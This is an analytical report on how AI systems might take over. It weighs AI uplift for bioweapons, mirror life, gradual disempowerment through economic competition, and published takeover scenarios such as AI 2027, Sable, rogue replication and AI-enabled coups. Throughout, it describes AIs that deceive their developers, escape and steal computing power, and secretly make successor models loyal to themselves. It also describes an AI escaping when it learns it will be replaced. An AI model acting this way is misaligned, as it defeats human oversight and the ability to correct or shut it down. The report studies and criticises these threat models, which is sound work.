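Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), which was not a significant difference. On average the people with AI got further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced success.

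The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A real attacker would face difficulties that the participants did not. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project or keep it secret. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training and a newer model.

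Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that advice had become more accurate by 2026. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial probably understates how much a current model could help. Better text will not help as much if the main problem was a lack of manual skill.

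AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Breen and colleagues gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, reports that novices with AI consistently beat those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several sets. The gap between these results and those of the laboratory trial suggests that physical work is a substantial barrier, though the two studies used different tasks.

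Experts disagree about how dangerous existing AI models already are. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that these models can guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots "relatively limited", according to a summary of a New York Times analysis by the Greek news site Enikos. He is more worried about models trained directly on genetic data. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute said such models had designed working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

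AI developers test for these dangers and set thresholds for stronger safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September the company said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to weaponize pathogens. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now vet users who want access to the most advanced capabilities.

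### An AI acting alone

None of this shows that an AI would attack on its own initiative. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials for one, or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen. Its greater concern is that an agent with a broad research goal and little supervision might do something dangerous that nobody asked for. Such an accident could be terrible, but it would not be an attempt to take power.

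The laboratory trial is relevant to an AI that needs people to do the physical work. If novices cannot do the work with an AI's help, an AI cannot simply hire anyone. But the trial's participants decided what to ask, and two in five of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. An AI running the project could watch through a camera and correct each mistake. It could also employ a trained technician, who would need less help but might be more likely to realize what the work was for.

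An AI acting alone would also have to stay hidden throughout, so METR's finding that agents are much worse at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering matters at least as much as their scores on biology tests. A human attacker can supply the motive, workspace and caution, and use AI only for technical advice. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about human attackers with AI help than about an AI that gets people to carry out its own attack.

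### The warning about mirror life

Some biologists are worried about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

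In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating a mirror bacterium. Some of them had previously seen doing so as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Immune systems often recognize molecules by their shape, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that it could cause severe infections in people, animals and plants faster than society could produce countermeasures.

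The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The scientists who issued the warning thought the technology was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, suggests ten to thirty years.

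If the warning is right, isolated communities would be less safe than RAND's study implies. A remote village can turn visitors away, but it could not easily keep out bacteria that infected crops or lived in soil. Whoever released the bacteria would also have no obvious way to stop them.

Scientists are closer to agreement than governments are. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports that nearly all scientists oppose creating mirror life but are finding it difficult to prevent. They want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines, so they have to decide where research should stop. A scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General issued a warning in 2026, and researchers met in Singapore that September to discuss the problem. RAND has proposed a strategy for preventing anyone in the world from creating mirror life. But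 in July 2026 Parker and colleagues wrote that governments had not yet set out any policy response.

### Could better defences stop an attack?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks writers on AI takeover underestimate how well people could defend themselves. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin (2025) objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

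He proposes three kinds of defence. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would clean the air. Sensors would tell people within hours that they were infected and would detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment. Other treatments would strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would reduce the spread of airborne disease by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, which together make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

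Common estimates of R0 for the most contagious natural diseases range from about 12 to 18. Cutting transmission eighteenfold would reduce the average number of people each patient infects to 1 or less, so outbreaks would tend to die out.

The result depends heavily on how widely these defences are used. If each covered a random half of the relevant places or people, clean air would reduce transmission by a factor of 1.6, early detection by 1.5 and the immune treatments by 1.2. Together they would reduce it by a factor of about 2.9, which would slow a very contagious disease but not stop it.

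Buterin thinks defences could be valuable if they made an attack likely to fail in part, though he does not claim that people would win easily. His reason is that an already powerful AI would have a lot to lose. If the AI would lose nine times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from a successful one, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. However, an AI that expected people to shut it down anyway would have little to lose, so this deterrence might not work on it.

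His argument assumes that the local authorities running physical security don't all answer to the same AI, that the AI can't disable everyone's defences by hacking, and that it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He also excludes mirror life and tiny killer drones from his biological argument, though he thinks people could find defences against these too.

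Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could help people prepare for any particular attack. His main objection was that there might not be a friendly AI. In his scenario, the most advanced AIs are all secretly hostile, and the companies and governments that would build the defences trust them. The AIs could work on many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

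Yudkowsky doubted that people would prepare in time, since they seldom build defences before a disaster and often neglect them afterwards. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company's staff could ask human experts for the fifty best defensive ideas and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, that would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant.

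Kokotajlo's objection is strongest for technologies that only advanced AI could develop. It applies less well to filters and ventilation, which people can install now and check without an AI's help. Yudkowsky's doubt seems more important for these, because the obstacle is getting someone to pay for enough of them. Governments have started to fund related work. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. After a series of exercises about an AI-assisted biological threat, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommended better disease surveillance and early warning.

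The disagreement also depends on how much power the AI has before it attacks. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single strike. He still thought humanity's position would be grim, because by then the AI would have the trust of its developer and the US government. If the AI used this trust to hold back defences, it would already have gained influence over the institutions that might have stopped it. Without such influence, its attack would depend on nobody having built those defences.

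### When a collapse would be enough

Extinction requires much more than takeover does. By Kokotajlo's test, people have lost once they have no realistic chance of reversing the outcome. An AI could meet this test while millions of people were still alive, if they were too scattered, hungry or frightened to act against it.

How many deaths this would take is very uncertain. The Jemez could still revolt after heavy losses, but they grew their own food and could organize through neighbouring villages. A modern government relies on electricity, telephones and fuel deliveries, so it might stop functioning after far smaller losses. Local groups could outlast it, though, and even a small one can damage a power line or a data centre without orders from the capital.

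An AI that was not yet self-sufficient would probably lose its chips and electricity in such a collapse. If it needed only a few thousand workers, it might try to keep them alive while everyone else fell ill. But it would then have to feed them, guard them and make them obey, so it would still be ruling people.

A self-sufficient AI would not have this problem. It could let human societies collapse and defend its sites against the survivors, without having to find everyone in hiding. But people might already be unable to shut down an AI with that much infrastructure and force, in which case it could have prevailed without releasing a biological agent.

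## Could AIs displace human institutions by outcompeting them?

People could lose control of society if companies, governments and consumers kept choosing AIs over human workers because the AIs were better or cheaper. Each choice might be legal and sensible for whoever made it, whereas people would stop an AI from running a hidden business or releasing a pathogen if they knew about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that enough of these choices could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI tried to seize power.

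The argument is a good explanation of why people would lose bargaining power. It is less convincing as a case that they would lose all their influence, because that depends heavily on whether AIs do what their owners and governments want.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments provide much of what people want partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They put more weight on the fact that these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, workers spend their wages on things they want, and other companies make those things. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. If AIs did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people need.

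Governments depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. A ruler who antagonizes the army risks a coup, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the country with machines would need its citizens even less. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

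Ideas have also depended on people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited its harm. If AIs wrote most of what people read, and passed ideas to other AIs, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would imitate it with little prompting. This did little damage, and people did much of the spreading.

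Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government can move the problem elsewhere when it tries to correct an unhealthy economy. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep their taxes low.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival, but relative disempowerment could count as a takeover under Kokotajlo's test for a lasting conquest if people could no longer reverse it.

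### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline several years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), which begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count the votes, but it cannot learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote.

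In a scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AIs would become much better at raising profits or reducing reported crime than at achieving what those figures are supposed to represent. For example, police could reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures, until the system became too complicated for them to understand.

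He also described a more violent ending, in which training might produce AIs that seek influence for its own sake. These AIs would behave well as long as good behaviour brought them more influence. During a war or natural disaster, many might stop cooperating at once, and by then people would depend on them too much to recover.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts more of the blame on competition. In one of his stories, companies buy software that can do a manager's job. Those that automate more of their decisions make deals faster, and the others have to copy them or fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and machinery, forming what Critch calls a production web. They stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the records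 they need to understand what the companies are doing.

In another version, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or decline. By the time people agree that something is wrong, governments cannot close the production web without fighting the companies and the many people who rely on them. The machines then use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

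Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and she catches up. Likewise, it would make little difference which job or company was automated first, and repairing one AI would not change where the economy was heading. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch estimated in 2024 that such a process added about 50 percentage points to humanity's risk of extinction, though this figure is a personal judgement.

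Competition explains why people in these stories would hand over so much, but it doesn't explain why the stories end in disaster. A company that really served its shareholders could be fully automated, trade with other automated companies and still leave enough farmland to feed its shareholders. The disaster depends on Critch's assumption that the automated companies' real objectives are opaque and only roughly match what people wanted.

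### How fast an AI-run sector could outgrow the rest

Suppose AIs run 1 percent of an economy and their sector grows by 30 percent a year, while the human-run sector grows by 3 percent. Each year the size of the AI sector relative to the human one rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26. After t years, the AI sector's share of total output is

1 ÷ (1 + 99 × (1.03 ÷ 1.30)ᵗ)

The AI-run sector's share is 3 percent after five years, 9 percent after ten and 25 percent after fifteen. It reaches half in just under twenty years and 92 percent after thirty. The human-run sector never shrinks and is 80 percent larger after twenty years, so people working in it might see nothing wrong.

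The table shows how the date changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Years until AIs produce half of output |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| AI sector starts at 0.1 percent of output | 30 |
| AI sector grows 60 percent a year | 10 |
| AI sector grows 15 percent a year | 42 |
| AI sector grows 10 percent a year | 70 |
| Human-run sector shrinks 3 percent a year | 16 |
| AI sector's prices fall 15 percent a year | 65 |

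The AI sector's starting size matters much less than its growth rate. Growth of 30 percent a year would multiply its output by 190 in twenty years, which few industries have ever achieved. Binder describes factories that build more factories. These would grow even faster, but only once machines could do all the work.

AIs could do most of an economy's work while their measured share of output was still small, because the prices of what they produce could fall as they produced more. If AIs produced 30 percent more each year and charged 15 percent less for it, their revenue would grow by only about 10 percent a year. Something similar has happened in farming, which produces far more food than it did two centuries ago but accounts for a tiny share of rich countries' GDP.

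The example also assumes that somebody buys all this output. If the only customers were people who earned their money in the human-run sector, they would have to spend a fifth of their income on AI products after thirteen years, and all of it within twenty. Growth would have to slow long before then, unless the AI sector's owners spent their profits on its products or the government taxed those profits and gave people the money. AI companies could also keep growing by selling machines and services to each other, as in Critch's production web, and would then hardly need human customers.

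If AI companies produced half of economic output, the effects would depend on who owned and controlled them. If pension funds owned the companies and the companies obeyed them, people might simply be much richer. If a few hundred families owned the companies, most other people would depend on a shrinking share of the economy or on the families' generosity. AIs themselves would gain power only if they decided how to use the profits, whether or not they were the legal owners. Rogue agents earning money in secret would control their profits from the start, but they would have to grow while people tried to shut them down.

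### Settlers who did not need anyone to rule

Spain ruled central Mexico through local institutions. Colonists who wanted land and brought their own labour did not need to, because they were building a copy of the society they had left. In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), the historian Alfred Crosby argued that European settlers succeeded in temperate regions partly because they brought crops, weeds, livestock and diseases that thrived there.

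These copies grew quickly. According to Belich, in *Replenishing the Earth*, the number of English-speakers rose from 12 million in 1780 to 200 million in 1930, or about 1.9 percent a year. He attributes this growth to a combination of historical changes, including cheap mass transport across oceans, and rejects the idea that the settlers had superior institutions or culture. The figure includes many people whose ancestors spoke other languages, so it measures the growth of a society more than of a population.

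New Zealand's history resembles the growth example quite closely. In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived there among perhaps 80,000 Māori, making up between 2 and 3 percent of the population. The European population then grew by about 21 percent a year, mostly through immigration, and by the 1858 census Europeans slightly outnumbered the Māori. By 1896 there were about 700,000 settlers and 42,000 Māori.

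At first the settlers needed the Māori, who supplied the young town of Auckland with much of its food. This gave the Māori some bargaining power, which they lost as the settlers started their own farms. In 1858 several tribes chose a king, hoping to unite their people against further land sales. War began in 1860, and British troops invaded the king's territory, the Waikato, in 1863. The colonial government then confiscated large areas of land.

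The settlers had become far stronger by growing alongside the Māori, but they still used an army and the law to take the land they could not buy. The Mapuche were hard to rule, but this did not protect them once Chile had grown much stronger and wanted their land more than it wanted to rule them.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. People own the AI companies and write the laws that govern them, whereas the Māori did not own the settlers' farms or elect the settlers' first governments. People also decide how many chips to make and what to connect them to, while the Māori could not control the countries the settlers came from. Disease also weakened the Māori. Britain paid for much of the war, but an AI sector that outgrew the human one would have no such support unless some government backed it.

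Kulveit and colleagues draw a milder comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America today. Digital media and modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce ambitious work and reach a wider audience, yet their cultures have little influence over the countries around them. Human culture might likewise flourish in a world shaped largely by AIs.

### Carvalho's comparison with colonialism

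The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks the effects could be much worse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he describes a worst case that he considers unlikely but possible, and calls the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism its closest precedent. Many colonized peoples could no longer keep up ways of working, worshipping and living together that had lasted for thousands of years, and could not easily join the new economy.

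Carvalho thinks AI could start a similar collapse in human abilities. In 2023 Google DeepMind's programming system went from matching the average competitor in coding contests to beating 85 percent of competitors. A student who reads about this has less reason to learn programming. If many students give up, the same system might beat 95 percent of the next generation without improving. Companies then replace more programmers, and fewer young people know anyone who does skilled work.

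He gives some evidence against this himself. After a Google DeepMind system beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied its moves and improved, and in 2023 one of them beat a leading Go program by exploiting its weaknesses. Colonial governments also did much more than outcompete people. Carvalho notes that they confiscated land, took children from their families and attacked religious practices. The precedent shows that a society can lose its skills and institutions within a few generations, but it is weak evidence that competition alone could cause such a loss.

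His account of how the AI sector might grow is more original. He expects governments to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data for fear of falling behind China. With lighter regulation and government backing, these companies could buy up power plants, chip makers and their own customers. The old laws would remain in force but apply to a shrinking share of the economy.

A feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith, and peasants to grow his food, so he had some reason to keep them alive. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots. The robots grow the family's food and make its clothes. The family no longer pays wages or sells anything, so the government has little to tax. GDP could fall while the owners lived better than ever, and they would have no economic reason to care what happened to anyone else.

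The danger here is that a few people would control the AIs, which would not be an AI takeover in this report's sense. It could become one if the owners came to rely on their AIs so completely that they controlled them only in name.

### How could anyone tell that it was happening?

If AIs were replacing people, workers' share of income should fall, but writers disagree about whether it has already fallen. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share of American GDP as stable for over a century, while Carvalho wrote that workers' share of US income had fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. He says this happened before AI was widely used, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

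Carvalho also cites considerable evidence that AI was making people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development. But that evidence is about people working with AI, so it is a poor guide to what happens once a company no longer needs those people.

Companies that let AIs make the decisions would provide more direct evidence. The AI that recruited staff for Andon Labs' shop in 2026 is a small example. However, Andon Labs remained the legal employer, and one shop is little evidence about ordinary companies.

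People may also be slow to see a threat to their own position. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Carvalho cites, 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 percent expected it to affect their own jobs. Carvalho attributes the gap to wishful thinking, though AI could have a major effect on the workforce without affecting most jobs.

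The theory is hard to test because it fits both good and bad news about jobs in the early stages of automation. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first because people are still essential for tasks that machines cannot do. Wages collapse once too few of those tasks remain, which happens before automation is complete.

The paper suggests measuring disempowerment by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AIs make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. A rapid rise in unsupervised spending would be better evidence of disempowerment than a rise in the number of people using chatbots.

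### Would human owners keep the returns?

People own the AI companies, so they might lose their wages and still live well on dividends. A government could also buy shares for every citizen.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology is changing quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports a warning about relative disempowerment, but it is weaker evidence for anything worse, since many aristocrats remained rich for generations and the people who overtook them still had to obey laws that protected property.

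Owners could fall behind AIs even if nobody cheated them. Suppose two AI companies of equal size both earn a return of 30 percent a year. The first reinvests everything, while the second pays a sixth of its profits to shareholders, so it grows by 25 percent a year. After eighteen years, the second company is half the size of the first. If the first company's AIs actually controlled it, their share of the economy would grow at the expense of people who wanted to spend some of their money.

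Christiano raises the more serious problem that investors might own profitable companies but be unable to use their wealth as they wish. Their AI advisers could learn to convince them that their money was having an effect when it was not. Widespread ownership would protect people from Carvalho's elite but not from this deception. Their dividends would give them real power only if the AIs carrying out their instructions were honest.

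### Can law restrain the competition?

Governments could require people to make important decisions, forbid AIs to own property, and tax AI companies to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues propose such measures but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that keeps strict rules may fall behind one that does not.

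Laws have restrained competition before. Rich countries banned child labour in factories and remained rich, although other countries allowed it for much longer. But that ban cost them less as schooling became more valuable, while a ban on using AI could become more expensive every year. Countries would probably need an international agreement to keep such a ban for long.

Carvalho and Critch disagree about whether competition is the problem or the remedy. Carvalho wants regulators to keep AI companies competing, so that none of them can dictate terms to a government. He notes that the first American antitrust law, passed in 1890, was meant to prevent dangerous concentrations of power as well as high prices. Critch fears competition because it pushes every company to remove the people who slow it down. Breaking up an AI monopoly might therefore protect citizens from its owners while making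 it harder for any company to keep people in charge.

Companies can keep people in control and stay competitive if every company has to follow the same rule. For instance, a requirement that people approve large investments would not put a company at a disadvantage if it also applied to its rivals. Enforcing the rule would be difficult, because a person can approve thousands of decisions without understanding any of them.

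### Could loyal AIs make institutions stronger?

If AIs reliably did what people wanted, they could expose corruption, explain laws to citizens and negotiate on behalf of people who cannot afford lawyers. An honest AI adviser could also warn its owner that everyone was delegating too much to AIs, then help arrange an agreement to delegate less.

Kulveit and colleagues support some of these uses, including AI delegates that represent individuals, but they argue that making each AI obedient is not enough. Without disobeying anyone, one AI may increase a company's profits in a way that helps drive people out of an industry, and another may help the company lobby against a tax. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

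This seems right about AIs that only follow narrow instructions, but less persuasive about AIs that understand and care about what their users would want on reflection. People with such advisers would still have conflicting interests, and some might use their advisers to dominate others, but they would be better at recognizing a shared disaster than people are now. The case for gradual disempowerment is therefore strongest if AIs turn out as Christiano feared, excellent at reaching measurable targets but poor at telling people what those targets leave out.

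### Is this really a bypass?

An AI-run economy that grows beside the human one bypasses existing institutions, at least at first. Critch's companies can trade with each other without controlling a ministry or a bank, and they stop depending on the people around them because they can supply their own needs.

Governments, by contrast, could keep their elections, parliaments and courts while AIs wrote the laws, assessed the taxes and operated the weapons. If those AIs did not follow human instructions, that would be institutional capture, even though officials had given them the work one task at a time.

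Gradual disempowerment probably also requires governments to lose the ability to control AIs by force. However large the AI sector became, a government that still controlled the police, the army and the electricity supply could tax it, break it up or switch it off. In Critch's stories, the companies' sites are too well defended for that, so at some point machines have acquired the means to resist an army. In Christiano's account, the state loses control from within, when military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out.

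People might pass the point of no return well before such an order. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AIs could stop them from reversing the change. A government could test whether it was still in control by shutting down something important, but the more it depended on AIs, the more disruptive the shutdown would be.

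## Would an AI bypass institutions when it could use them?

In most published takeover scenarios, people build the AI's factories. The AI wins the trust of a company or a government, uses their money and legal authority to build machines, and turns on them only once the machines can run without human help. In a few scenarios, an AI bypasses institutions throughout, but those scenarios either rely on technology that nobody has invented or end without a takeover.

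The scenarios are stories, so they are not evidence that any of this would happen. They are useful because writing them meant deciding where an AI would get its chips, workers and electricity at each stage, which general arguments about takeover can leave vague.

### How the AI gets its factories in each story

In the simplest scenario, Bostrom's, an AI prepares in secret before it acts openly. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his book, says that researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of this work and becomes far more capable. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it has to. When it acts openly, it may start by killing people to remove opposition.

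Bostrom thought people might also die without any attack. In a passage that the website Quotewise reproduces, he imagines an AI destroying the human habitat by covering the Earth with solar panels, nuclear reactors and other installations, perhaps within days or weeks. An AI that could build this fast would gain little from commanding governments.

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI, Agent-4, has developed goals of its own. In the darker of its two endings, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly stage a coup, but it keeps working through the government because people might still manage to switch it off.

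In the race ending of the scenario AI 2027, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart each warn their own country's military in 2028 that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones and waive regulations there. Investors provide trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs build the factories, following Agent-5's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then agree on a joint successor, which both governments wrongly believe will serve their citizens. The successor expands with official permission until people are in its way, and kills them in 2030.

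Kokotajlo and his co-authors suggest that people probably lost their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before the zones existed. By Kokotajlo's own test for a lasting conquest, then, this AI wins by capturing institutions, although the robots later allow it to do without them.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI called Sable begins outside institutions. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer and gets about 2,000 chips to run it on, through theft, fraud or blackmail. Other copies earn money as freelancers, befriend lonely people and sabotage rival AI companies. A human helper sets up some robots in a remote barn.

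Sable causes a slow epidemic at this stage instead of killing everyone, because it still needs people to maintain the data centres, as Scott Alexander explains in a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Governments and companies give it enormous computing power to look for cures, and robots take over the jobs of people who have died. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself without changing its goals. It soon develops molecular machines and no longer needs people.

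Sable creates an emergency in which people have good reasons to supply what it wants, without anyone putting it in charge of a government. It depends on people for years before it can do without them.

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a variant of Kokotajlo's scenario, AIs bypass institutions much more thoroughly. After somebody openly releases a capable model in mid-2026, copies start renting computers and multiplying, and they number about 100,000 by November. About 70 percent of them try to earn money, 20 percent carry out cyberattacks for governments, and 3 percent pursue destructive goals. The population reaches 1.7 million by mid-2027. That October, Agent-4 learns that a safer AI is about to replace it and escapes too.

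These AIs do not win. The United States and China respond to the danger by jointly building a trustworthy superintelligence and secure hardware that rogue AIs cannot use. Agent-5, which Agent-4 has developed in hiding, has fewer resources than its opponent and accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space. As of early October 2026, nobody had found a rogue population anywhere near 100,000, so Ånestrand's dates look too early.

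### Coups with loyal machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people who use AI to seize a state. Forethought describes three ways in which very advanced AI could free them from needing the cooperation of soldiers and officials:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could order its AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until an army bought robots that had it.
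- A few people could keep for themselves AIs that surpass human experts at designing weapons, hacking or planning.

The plotters might not need most of the army. Coup plotters have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening.

A coup like this would leave people in power, but an AI could follow the same steps for its own benefit. Agent-4 secretly makes Agent-5 serve it, just as Forethought fears a chief executive might secretly make AIs serve him or her. Forethought also warns that AIs might only pretend to be loyal to a coup leader and later seize power themselves. Seizing power would probably be easier after the coup, because the AIs would have to deceive one ruler instead of a parliament, courts and an army.

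The table compares the five accounts.

| Account | What the attacker takes over | What it builds | What it destroys | Does it bypass institutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Little, beyond escaping its developer if necessary | Molecular factories and power plants | Humanity, deliberately or as a side effect | Possibly throughout |
| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Its developer and the US government | Robots and factories in special zones | Humanity | Only at the end |
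| Yudkowsky and Soares | Stolen chips and its developer's next model | Robots, then molecular machines | Much of the population, then everyone | At the start and the end |
| Ånestrand | Rented and stolen computing power | More copies and a stronger successor | Some infrastructure | Mostly, but it does not take over |
| Forethought | An army, a state or an AI company | Weapons and a loyal AI workforce | Checks on the ruler's power | No |

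Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book's story is not a prediction. Any particular path is unlikely because it depends on a long series of plausible choices, but they think the outcome is easier to predict because many paths lead to it. However, the path affects people's chances of stopping the AI. If the AI needs human factories for three years, people have three years to find out what it is doing.

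### What institutions could give an AI

Governments and large companies already have land, factories, weapons and millions of workers, and they can give orders that people accept as legitimate. During the Second World War, the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and an AI with a government's support could convert industry in a similar way.

To see how much time this might save, suppose that an AI needs $1 trillion worth of machinery before it can do without people. It could build up a hidden business that starts with $10 million worth, or persuade a government to provide the whole amount. If machinery worth *k* doubles in value every *T* years, the time it takes to reach *K* is

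T × log₂(K ÷ k)

Here *K* is 100,000 times *k*, so growing from *k* to *K* takes nearly 17 doublings. At one doubling a year, the hidden business would need almost 17 years. An AI that could win over a government in five years would save a lot of time, even if the government then took several years to build everything. If the machinery doubled every week, the hidden business would need only four months, and persuading a government might take longer.

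These figures are invented, and they make the hidden business look better than it would be, since it would have to grow in secret. A legal business can also buy what it cannot make. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that the robot economy in *AI 2027* would double in about a year if it were completely separate from the human economy, and that it doubles faster because the two trade.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* mentions factory construction times and regulations as two reasons why sceptics expect AIs to change the economy slowly. Capturing a government would remove some of this delay, because a government can waive its regulations quickly, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive.

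Computing power is another reason for an AI to stay inside an institution. Sable's developer first runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. On the 2,000 chips Sable gets after escaping, the same computation would take 67 days.

Comparing two of the stories gives a similar result. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million at human speed. Ånestrand's 1.7 million rogue AIs would need to run at about nine times human speed to match that, and most of them are copies of a weaker model.

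### Why an AI might avoid governments anyway

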